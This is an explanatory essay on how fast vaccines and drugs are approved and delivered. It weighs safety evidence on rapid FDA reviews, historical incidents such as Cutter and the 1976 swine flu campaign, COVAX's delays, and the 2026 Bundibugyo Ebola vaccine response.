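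Adults may consent to serious risks for other people's benefit, which seems to favour allowing trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The stronger objection in 2020 was practical, because researchers first had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that infected people without making them very ill. Britain began the first such study in March 2021, three months after it had started vaccinating the public. Killingley and colleagues (2022) report that 18 of 34 volunteers became infected and none fell seriously ill, though most of the infected lost some of their sense of smell. Pfizer's conventional trial had taken only three and a half months to produce its first efficacy result, because so many people were catching Covid.

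Challenge trials are more useful when cases are rare or unpredictable and doctors can cure the disease. In 2016, the FDA licensed a cholera vaccine for travellers based largely on evidence from one such trial. For a new virus, these trials could save time only if laboratories had done much of the preparation beforehand.

### Are quickly approved drugs less safe?

The best-known evidence comes from the FDA review deadlines that Congress introduced in 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals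 are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team published corrections but stood by its conclusion.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem, which meant a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety announcement. The study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, compares the rates of these events:

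| Type of approval | Rate of safety events, relative to other products |
|---|---|
| Close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 |
| Accelerated approval, based on early signs of benefit | 2.20 |
| Review of less than 200 days | 0.46 |

The products with the quickest reviews had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, although they should have had more if speed itself were dangerous.

A likely explanation is that application quality affects both speed and safety. Reviewers can approve a strong application quickly but argue over a doubtful one until the deadline, and the doubtful drug may cause safety problems later however long they spend on it. Carpenter's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that reviewers under pressure miss problems. Telling the two apart would require something like randomly assigned deadlines.

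Accelerated approval usually rests on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, and often on smaller trials, so reviewers have less evidence however long they take. These drugs also tend to treat serious diseases, for which doctors accept greater risks. These differences may partly explain why Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) found 38% more safety changes to the labels of drugs from the FDA's expedited pathways than to those of other drugs. CSPI (2026), an American consumer group, cites that figure as evidence against very fast reviews. The figure is a good reason to watch such drugs closely after approval, but it is weaker evidence on how long a review should last.

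### The Cutter polio vaccine and the swine flu campaign

American officials licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, within hours of the announcement that its large field trial had succeeded. The vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, some children given doses from Cutter Laboratories in California were becoming paralysed, because the company had failed to kill all the virus in some batches.

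According to Paul Offit's *The Cutter Incident, 50 Years Later* (2005), the faulty batches amounted to 120,000 doses. They caused mild polio in about 40,000 children, permanently paralysed 51 and killed five. The virus also spread from the children to relatives and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five more.

The field trial had been thorough, but the vaccine it tested had undergone stricter checks than the vaccine the public received. Manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and the government had all checked the trial batches. After licensing, officials relied mainly on the companies' own tests and did not require them to report every batch that failed. The government halted the programme in May, then gradually restarted it with tighter tests. It also greatly expanded the office that regulated vaccines. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health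 left their jobs. A jury later found Cutter liable even though the company had not been negligent, and Offit blames that verdict for driving companies out of vaccine production.

The 1976 swine flu campaign had a different fault. That winter a flu virus resembling the deadly strain of 1918 infected as many as 230 soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

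Officials stopped the campaign in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. A longer review would not have revealed this risk, because even a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have produced only 0.2 extra cases on average. Officials could find it only by monitoring a mass campaign.

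The government would have done better to stockpile the swine flu vaccine over the summer and use it only if the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) criticised officials for treating manufacture and mass vaccination as a single decision. The government went ahead with vaccination and later paid close to $100 million in compensation. The head of the Centers for Disease Control also lost his job. It is much harder to establish how many people later refused other vaccines because of the affair.

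### What waiting costs

Delay also kills people, though we can rarely identify them. In an unusually clear case, the RECOVERY investigators announced their dexamethasone result at a press conference a month before a journal published it. Knowlson and colleagues estimate that waiting for the journal would have led to more than 200 additional deaths in Britain alone. Because few people hear about deaths from delay, while a death from a bad drug may cause a scandal, regulators have more reason to fear approving a drug too soon than too late.

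Whether to wait depends on how many lives the product would save in the meantime and how likely further checks are to find a serious fault. If a vaccination campaign would prevent 500 deaths a day, delaying it three weeks for more checks would lead to 10,500 deaths. If the checks have a 10% chance of finding a fault, they are worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise kill more than 105,000 people, including those who die because the scandal led them to refuse good vaccines. For a drug that saves one life a day, the threshold falls to 210 deaths. A quick decision makes much more sense for a pandemic vaccine than for a drug with good alternatives.

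Approval also saves lives only if there are doses to give. Pfizer shipped about 3 million doses in the first week after the FDA's decision. If the FDA had decided three weeks earlier, some of the people who received those doses would have been protected sooner, but later supplies depended on factories that were already running at full capacity.

A few more weeks of testing batches would probably have prevented the Cutter disaster. Delaying the vaccine by a year, however, would have done more harm than the bad batches did, since American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

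### America's one-month reviews

In June 2025 the FDA launched a program to review selected drugs in one to two months, instead of the usual six to twelve. A company received a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher if its drug served one of five goals, which included lower prices and manufacturing in the United States as well as medical aims such as responding to a health crisis. Voucher holders got closer contact with reviewers and a rolling review. The standards for approval stayed the same, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

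By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several of them at least eight months early, as McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The agency approved the weight-loss pill orforglipron 50 days after its application was filed. The FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026) describes this as the fastest decision on an entirely new drug in more than two decades.

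CSPI calculated a longer average of 102 days for the first seven approvals, counting from the announcement of each voucher. One of the seven received its voucher only three days before approval, and without it the average is 119 days. But CSPI's method can overstate review times, because companies may take up to two years to apply after receiving a voucher. CSPI counted 146 days for orforglipron, while the FDA counted 50. The FDA's figure may understate the review time, because rolling review lets staff start before the formal filing.

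Reuters found in January 2026 that FDA reviewers had delayed decisions on two of the drugs. They delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield after a patient died, and bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, because they had doubts about the trial data. The FDA later rejected bitopertin. In *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers*, BioSpace quoted Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, as saying the rejection was a sign that "the system works".

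Critics worry about both who chose the drugs and how fast they were reviewed. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers, and ten went to products from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Senior agency leaders, some of them political appointees, also discussed the reviewers' findings before a decision. Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

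It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews missed anything, because the oldest voucher approval is a year old and the median time to a first safety problem in the Downing study was 4.2 years.

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme. The health department says the scheme is still running, but the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under consideration.

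The scheme did not supply more reviewers. CSPI cites a report that the FDA's dermatology division had to drop its other work to review bitopertin, and still asked for more time. The agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Hurrying one application under those conditions probably delays others, including some that matter more to patients.

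## Why do approved products reach some people months or years late?

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) compares vaccine coverage between countries on 8 December 2021, a year after Britain began vaccinating the public. By then, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course of vaccine, versus 3.57% in low-income countries.

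After a regulator approves a product, someone still has to buy it and agree on who pays if it injures people. Shippers have to keep it cold, clinics need staff and records, and people have to want it. Many of these steps can't start until others are done. For example, a company won't ship a new vaccine until a contract covers its legal risk, and a clinic can't book appointments until it knows how many doses are coming.

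### Doses in American freezers

The United States had bought its Covid vaccines in advance and did not depend on another country's permission to use them. It still took months to turn deliveries into vaccinations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted both:

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses given | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
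| 20 January 2021 | 36.0 million | 16.5 million | 46% |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

Reporting delays accounted for some of the gap. Clinics had 72 hours to report a vaccination to their state, and the state had another 24 to check the data, so a dose could take four or five days to appear in the national count. In March the government was distributing about 21 million doses a week. The 32.8 million doses still unaccounted for at the end of that month were therefore about eleven days' supply, and late records could explain up to five of those days. By then the campaign was using vaccine almost as fast as it arrived, which it clearly had not been doing in December.

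GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) draws on January interviews with groups representing health officials, doctors and hospitals. Many of the people who had to plan the vaccination campaign were also tracing contacts or treating Covid patients. The CDC provided about $340 million to help states and other jurisdictions prepare, less than 2% of what the government had committed to the vaccine programme by mid-March. The agency was due to award $140 million of this on 15 December 2020, the day after vaccination began.

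States also did not know how many doses to expect. In the second week of Pfizer deliveries, 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data received an allocation at least a quarter smaller than their first. A rural county without a hospital might have to book a recreation centre or send out a van, and tell people which day to come. If the delivery is late or small, the booking and the staff's time are wasted.

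Federal guidance kept changing too. In December the CDC's advisers recommended starting with health workers and nursing home residents, followed by people over 75 and front-line workers. On 12 January the health secretary told states to include everyone over 65 and younger people with certain illnesses. He also said the government was releasing its whole supply instead of holding back second doses. Some states therefore expected larger deliveries, but three days later he said there was no reserve of second doses.

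There was a good case for widening eligibility in January, when more than half of the distributed doses were still unused. Strict priority groups protect the most vulnerable people when vaccine is scarce, but they slow a campaign if doses are held for eligible people who haven't come forward. Making the change without warning was a mistake. Some local health departments had taken no part in federal planning exercises, and they had little time to prepare for millions of newly eligible people.

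Some people also did not want the vaccine. Fewer staff in long-term care homes accepted it than officials had expected, and health workers told GAO that they lacked an authoritative source for answering false claims.

On 6 January the FDA determined that clinics could draw six doses instead of five from each Pfizer vial if they used syringes that wasted little liquid. Without any new factories, the same vials could then vaccinate a fifth more people.

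### COVAX joined the queue late

Poorer countries had the more basic problem of getting doses at all. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, an international funder of vaccines against epidemic diseases, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines jointly for the whole world.

Under the COVAX plan, countries would pool their money to back many vaccine candidates, then share whichever worked. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 lower-income countries. Each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for about 20% of its people, roughly the health workers and those at highest risk. COVAX offered rich countries insurance in case the vaccines they had chosen for themselves failed, and it offered poor countries the buying power of a large customer.

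COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. The billionth dose arrived in January 2022, so COVAX met only about half its target on time. It had delivered close to 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

Rich countries had signed their own contracts for Covid-19 vaccines, so they had little reason to wait for a shared supply through COVAX. COVAX had to raise money from donors before it could make firm commitments, and much of that money did not arrive until 2021. It announced its agreement with Pfizer, for up to 40 million doses, in January 2021, six months after the United States had placed its first order. The United States stayed out of COVAX in 2020 and promised it up to $4 billion in February 2021. By then manufacturers had sold much of what they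 could make that year.

COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine. When cases surged in India in spring 2021, the Indian government kept the company's doses for domestic use, and exports to COVAX did not resume until November. A larger budget would not have released those doses, but earlier contracts with factories in several countries would have reduced the damage.

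Watson and colleagues add that some companies failed to meet their obligations to COVAX, and that doses arrived unpredictably and sometimes close to their expiry dates. A health ministry that learns of a large delivery at short notice may not have enough vaccinators to use the doses before they expire.

Legal liability caused another delay. When hundreds of millions of people receive a vaccine, some will suffer injuries afterward, a few of which the vaccine may have caused, and insurers are reluctant to cover a product with a short record. In 1976 American manufacturers would not supply the swine flu vaccine until Congress agreed that the government would face the lawsuits. Covid vaccine makers wanted similar protection everywhere. Countries receiving donor-funded doses had to agree to cover the companies' legal costs, and COVAX set up a fund to compensate people who had serious side effects,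 without their having to go to court.

That arrangement worked less well where there was no government to sign. COVAX had reserved some doses for refugees and people in war zones, whom aid agencies would vaccinate. Several manufacturers wanted the agencies to accept the legal risk, which a charity can hardly do, and very few of these doses reached anyone.

COVAX still supplied most of the Covid vaccine that low-income countries received. But its design depended on rich countries buying through the pool, and it could not stop them from buying separately. Even with prompt funding, it would have had to compete with governments that could sign contracts sooner and pay more.

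### How many lives did the delay cost?

Watson and colleagues modelled the first year of Covid vaccination in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They fitted a model of transmission to each country's deaths, then ran it again with no vaccine. Using officially reported deaths, they estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million of the 18.1 million deaths that would have occurred without it. Using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year), they estimate that it prevented 19.8 million of 31.4 million. The second method is less certain in countries with poor records, but it includes many unreported Covid deaths.

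Both totals rest on the assumption that, without vaccines, people and governments would have behaved exactly as they did in 2021, when many countries were lifting restrictions because people were vaccinated. Many of those restrictions would otherwise have stayed, so vaccination probably prevented fewer deaths than the model suggests. It also prevented some lockdowns, which the death count doesn't include.

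The team then asked what would have happened if every country had met its targets for the end of 2021. COVAX's was to vaccinate 20% of people in the countries it supported, and WHO's was 40% everywhere. These estimates use excess deaths:

| | COVAX target (20%) | WHO target (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories that missed it | 41 | 96 |
| Further deaths prevented worldwide | 156,900 | 599,300 |
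| Further deaths prevented in low-income countries | 81,750 | 200,000 |
| Increase in lives saved in low-income countries | 45% | 111% |

Meeting COVAX's 20% vaccination target would have added less than 1% to the number of lives saved worldwide. The effect is small partly because the target was low, and many of the countries that COVAX supported reached it with doses from elsewhere. The model also multiplies each country's actual vaccinations by a constant factor throughout the year, so a country that began vaccinating in August still begins in August. The estimates therefore include deaths caused by too few doses but omit many of those caused by a late start.

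There is also disagreement about whether sending more doses abroad would have saved lives overall. In the model, 10,000 doses prevented 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, partly because richer countries had more of the effective mRNA vaccines. But these figures are averages. Rich countries had vaccinated most of their old people by the summer of 2021, and their later doses went increasingly to young adults and children. A dose given to a healthy 20-year-old in Europe would probably have done more good if given to a 70-year-old in a country that had hardly begun vaccinating.

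*Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* (Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2022) models Covid-19 vaccination in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro, which has about 17.3 million people and began vaccinating on 20 January 2021. It estimates that 31,657 fewer people would have died, a reduction of 45%, if the state had started 30 days earlier and vaccinated 0.5% of the population a day instead of 0.4%. The estimate combines both changes, so it overstates the effect of the earlier start alone.

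The model assumes that the state reaches 80% coverage, that people become immune as soon as the interval between doses has passed, and that immunity never fades. It takes the rate of transmission from data collected before the campaign, so it doesn't account for people becoming more careful as deaths rise. This matters most in the worst case, where the campaign starts 30 days late and moves more slowly, and the model projects 328,781 deaths. That is nearly 2% of the state's population, and officials would surely have imposed new restrictions long before deaths got that high.

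Some of the results also conflict. In one calculation, faster vaccination alone prevents 18,833 deaths, but in another, faster vaccination that also starts ten days earlier prevents only 15,129. An earlier and faster campaign would probably have saved thousands of lives in Rio, but the exact number is unreliable.

To start vaccinating 30 days earlier, on 21 December 2020, Brazil would have had to decide to buy vaccines sooner. Canada had begun a week before that date. Libotte and colleagues blame Brazil's slow campaign partly on the federal government, which had turned down Pfizer's vaccine in mid-2020.

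### Mpox: a five-year-old vaccine

A vaccine already existed when mpox became an emergency in 2024. Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes fever and painful sores, and it had been present in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for decades. When it spread to Europe and North America in 2022, the United States gave more than a million doses of vaccine within months. The Congo had no vaccination campaign until two years later, after a new strain had begun to spread between people in the east of the country.

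| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | The FDA licenses Bavarian Nordic's vaccine against smallpox and mpox |
| June 2024 | The Congo's regulator approves it for emergency use |
| 14 August 2024 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 5 September | The first doses, about 99,000 from the European Union, reach Kinshasa |
| 13 September | WHO prequalifies the vaccine |
| 5 October | Vaccination begins in Goma, in the east |

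The first vaccination came 52 days after the declaration, and for 30 of those days the doses were already in the country. Health workers had to move frozen vaccine across a country with few good roads, train vaccinators and explain the campaign to the public. Much of this could have happened over the summer, while officials were arranging the donation.

Fifty-two days is short compared with the five years that had passed since the American licence. WHO did not invite the manufacturer to apply for its endorsement until August 2024, and then took about five weeks to decide. An earlier application would have made it easier for UN agencies to buy the vaccine before the emergency. But it would not have provided the money for doses, and no large buyer was seeking them for central Africa while the disease stayed there.

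The first deliveries were also small. At two doses per person, they could fully vaccinate about 50,000 people in a country of more than 100 million. The vaccine was licensed only for adults at the time, although most of the country's cases were in children.

### Lenacapavir: arranging access before approval

The HIV drug lenacapavir reached poorer countries much sooner. People without HIV take it as an injection twice a year, and it prevents nearly all infections. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, and supplies from its American maker, Gilead, reached sub-Saharan Africa that November. It was the first HIV prevention product to reach both rich and poorer countries in the same year, according to *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) from the Global Fund, an international organisation that pays for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

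Cheaper generic copies of lenacapavir followed a year later. The first anywhere arrived in Zambia in November 2026, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Uganda was due to receive some within days and Zimbabwe in early 2027. Luthra and colleagues found that the median wait for a new vaccine in Gavi-supported countries was 5.4 years. Lenacapavir first reached African countries five months after its approval for prevention, and the first generic deliveries came seventeen months after that approval.

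Lenacapavir, Gilead's HIV prevention injection, rolled out quickly mainly because companies and funders did several jobs early. Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers in October 2024, eight months before the FDA's decision, so they could prepare production during the review. The Global Fund and the US government arranged to buy Gilead's own version until generics were available. Clinics that had treated HIV for two decades already had trained staff and knew many of the people who might want the injection.

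Lenacapavir was also an easier case than a pandemic vaccine, because rich countries were not competing for every dose and the FDA had already approved the drug as an HIV treatment in 2022. The Global Fund has an interest in presenting the programme as a success. A first shipment is also still a long way from general use. *South Africa Grapples With The Promise And Price Of Injectable Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the price was still an obstacle in South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country.

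### What the Pandemic Agreement would change

Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to prevent another scramble like the one in 2021. Its central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive a share of the products companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and drugs as they make them, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Half of that would go to WHO as an allocation and half would be for sale at affordable prices, according to BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

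That share could make a large difference. A fifth of the 11 billion Covid doses made by the end of 2021 would have been 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered in that time. WHO would also have received its share from the first weeks of production, when other buyers were supplied before COVAX. But all the manufacturers would have had to take part, and their governments would have had to allow the exports. The United States, where several of the largest producers are based, has left WHO and is not bound by the agreement.

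None of this is in force. The bargain depends on an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which countries postponed when they adopted the main text. Under the resolution in WHO (2025), countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans. The African countries would let each country or region keep control of its samples and raw data, and would require users to accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several forms of access.

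The two sides disagree most about when a company has to commit. More than 80 countries want enforceable contracts that tie access to benefits from the outset. They remember that promises made after a vaccine exists are easy to break. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience". The EU and other industrialised countries reply that requiring full contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and push scientists to get their data elsewhere.

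Covid vaccine makers began work within days of the release of the virus's sequence in January 2020, and a week of contract negotiations at that point could have delayed everything after it. But a country that expects nothing in return may withhold its samples, which would also delay the work. One option would be to let anyone begin research at once and require a contract before a company sells a product. That would avoid delaying early research, though countries would have less leverage over a company that already had what it needed.

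The ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 without an agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026, in German). Further rounds are due in January, February and March. Countries still intend to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

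The same assembly is due to receive non-binding advice on the legal risks of new pandemic vaccines, particularly in humanitarian crises, where COVAX's reserved doses got stuck. Third World Network, an advocacy group, complains that apart from the annex, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including those on sharing technology and spreading production to more countries.

In December 2021, WHO's members decided to negotiate the agreement. If they adopt the annex on time, negotiating the text alone will have taken nearly five and a half years, about six times as long as the first Covid vaccines took to get from genetic sequence to authorization. If a pandemic begins before the agreement comes into force, countries will not have to follow it, because the 2025 resolution only urges them to do so.

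## Did preparation speed up the response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak?

Preparation helped scientists get new vaccines into human trials within weeks in 2026, but by early December nobody knew whether any of them worked. On 17 May WHO declared an international emergency because Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, was spreading in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo entered an efficacy trial 197 days later, while the epidemic was still under way. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) calls it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

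### The 100 Days Mission

The outbreak tested the 100 Days Mission, an international goal that CEPI set out in 2021 and the G7 and G20 support. Its targets for the hundredth day of a pandemic threat are approved rapid tests that a clinic can run on the spot, a first treatment with emergency authorization, and a vaccine that also has emergency authorization and is ready for large-scale production. Meeting that deadline depends on work done before an outbreak, such as studying each dangerous family of viruses, keeping platform technologies ready, and arranging money and trial sites.

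In January 2026, less than four months before the outbreak, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the 100-day target, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that research funding for Ebola had fallen by 37% in the 2024 financial year. Only three vaccine candidates across all the priority diseases had moved to a later trial phase. Treatments were furthest behind, with little funding and few candidates past early trials. The United States was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, and in August 2025 it cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. The secretariat also warned that the systems for starting a rapid response remained "under-tested".

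The secretariat's annual scorecard also had a gap. It tracks at least one representative virus from each priority family, with Ebola and Marburg representing Bundibugyo's family, but it has no entry for Bundibugyo itself. Ebola already had a licensed vaccine, Ervebo, but it targets the Zaire species of the virus.

### What a 100-day Covid vaccine would have saved

CEPI supports its case for the mission with a study it commissioned and partly paid for. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled what would have happened if Covid vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's sequence became public. They used an extended version of Watson and colleagues' model and shifted the campaigns of 180 countries and territories, again excluding China, 232 days earlier without changing their pace.

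| Scenario | Further deaths prevented by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Vaccination starts 232 days earlier, restrictions stay as they were | 8.33 million |
| The same, with no supply shortages and with better health systems | 11.01 million |
| Vaccination starts 232 days earlier, governments lift restrictions sooner | 5.76 million |

The lowest estimate is the most believable, because governments did relax restrictions as vaccination spread. In that scenario, countries also avoid a combined 12,600 days of restrictions, about 70 days each on average. In the 8.33 million scenario, low-income countries account for only 260,000 of the lives saved, partly because the model assumes their vaccination campaigns would still be slow. LSHTM's *The 100 Days Mission* quotes Barnsley as saying that better infrastructure and fairer distribution would also save lives.

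All three scenarios assume that a vaccine is available. The real campaigns began with doses that factories had been making for months, so starting the same campaigns in April would have required large-scale production almost as soon as the sequence came out. Testing is a bigger obstacle. Pfizer needed three and a half months to get its first efficacy result, which is longer than the whole 100 days. To approve a vaccine that quickly, regulators would have to rely at first on antibody levels and on experience with similar vaccines. The study is good evidence of the benefits of having a vaccine in 100 days, but it doesn't show that this is feasible.

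### Eighty days to the first volunteer

| Date in 2026 | Days after the emergency declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 12 days before | WHO receives an alert about a deadly illness in Ituri province |
| 15 May | 2 days before | The Congo declares an Ebola outbreak |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| End of May | 14 | CEPI has funded three vaccine candidates |
| 2 July | 46 | WHO lists a test for emergency use; a treatment trial enrols its first patient |
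| 24 July | 68 | The first volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine in Britain |
| 3 August | 78 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine in Canada |
| 23 October | 159 | The efficacy trial is under way with Ervebo |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters the efficacy trial |

*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) compares these dates with those of the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. WHO declared an emergency 12 days after the first reports, compared with 138 days in West Africa. The first volunteer received a Bundibugyo vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. The same step took more than twice as long in West Africa, although early work on a vaccine had already begun.

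CEPI had arranged much of this in advance. Within three days of the declaration, it activated six standing networks for jobs such as laboratory testing, manufacturing and regulation. The Serum Institute of India then needed only 14 days to make the vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford's candidate. According to the University of Oxford (2026), the output was about 620,000 doses, of which the first trial needed 4,000. The rest were manufactured at risk, and cheaply, since CEPI's programme with Oxford and the Serum Institute cost $8.6 million.

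Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, and the West African response is an easy standard to beat. Declaring an emergency needs no new science, so the drop from 138 days to 12 is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can make a vaccine. Some of the later speed also came from work on Covid vaccines. Oxford's vaccine uses the same modified chimpanzee virus as AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, which the Serum Institute had already produced in bulk. Still, a first injection within 80 days is an achievement for a virus that hardly any company had worked on.

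On day 100, the mission had not fully met any of its three goals. The test WHO listed in July was molecular, and *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* describes a continuing need for simpler tests near the patient. The treatment trial was still recruiting. It aims for 700 to 1,000 patients and tests an antibody and the antiviral remdesivir, separately and together, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*. No regulator had approved a Bundibugyo vaccine.

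### The next 129 days

Oxford's vaccine took 68 days to get from the emergency declaration to its first volunteer, and another 129 to reach the efficacy trial. Doses had been available since July, so manufacturing did not delay the efficacy trial. Reviewers were waiting for evidence, and in June Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* had described the animal data on this type of vaccine against Bundibugyo as very limited. On 4 November, after reviewing animal and early human results, WHO's advisers recommended adding the vaccine to the trial, and the first participant received it 26 days later.

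Ervebo was already licensed, hundreds of thousands of people had received it, and WHO could draw on a stockpile, so it needed neither a factory nor a new safety trial. Yet the efficacy trial did not begin until October. Some of that delay was reasonable, because Ervebo might not work against Bundibugyo. Clinical Trials Arena reports that four studies had found only low levels of antibodies that recognised the virus. WHO's panel thought the vaccine might prevent deaths without doing much to prevent illness or transmission.

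In August the panel recommended a trial of Ervebo, but on 13 October organisers were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The Congo has had 17 Ebola outbreaks, so another was predictable, even if the virus species was not. Its regulator and ethics committees could have reviewed a general trial plan years earlier, leaving only the choice of vaccine to settle during the emergency.

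American efficacy trials of Covid vaccines began six to seven months after the virus's sequence came out. The Bundibugyo vaccine reached the same stage about six and a half months after the emergency declaration. It was developed in a harder setting, but the five years of preparation since Covid seem to have shortened the time needed to reach efficacy trials very little.

### The vaccine that protected monkeys in 2014

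The vaccine candidate with the strongest animal evidence was further behind. Thomas Geisbert of the University of Texas Medical Branch helped develop this vaccine, which uses the same method as Ervebo, after the first known Bundibugyo outbreak in 2007. In a 2014 study, a single dose protected every monkey his team then exposed to the virus. Michigan Public's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026) reports that in June there were too few doses for large trials. No Bundibugyo vaccine of this type had been through a human trial.

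Companies had no reason to go further, because Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012, and nobody could say when there would be another or who would pay. A Gavi article calls this a clear case of market failure. It was co-written by Kate Kelland of CEPI, which benefits if funders agree. But in *Underinvestment in diagnostic and vaccine research & development*, Ly (2026), a university virologist, also blames a lack of investment.

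After the outbreak began, CEPI offered more than $60 million in push funding and Gavi approved up to $40 million to encourage manufacturers to build capacity. That money could have saved much more time if it had been spent before 2026. An early human trial of Geisbert's vaccine and a few thousand stored doses would have let researchers start an efficacy trial without first repeating the work of the previous decade. A government could not have known that this virus would be next, so it would have had to pay for several such vaccines and expect most to go unused.

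CEPI also said in August that it needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. South Korea and Italy had joined its backers by the end of November. It is hard to tell how much delay the shortage caused, since Oxford's doses already existed and the trial's last visible obstacle was approval. The sum was modest for an emergency of this size, equal to about 8% of the more than $1.6 billion that donors had disbursed for the wider response by early December.

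### The virus had a head start

The 100-day period started on 17 May, but the virus had probably been spreading for several weeks. Health workers had found about 500 suspected cases by that date, according to *The cost of blind spots*, though laboratories later ruled some of them out.

In April, four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri. Kapila (2026), in *DRC's Ebola Lessons*, calls this the classic warning of a haemorrhagic fever, because malaria and typhoid rarely kill the staff who treat them. WHO received the alert on 5 May. If officials had acted on the April deaths, they could have responded at least several days and perhaps weeks earlier, when there were far fewer contacts to trace.

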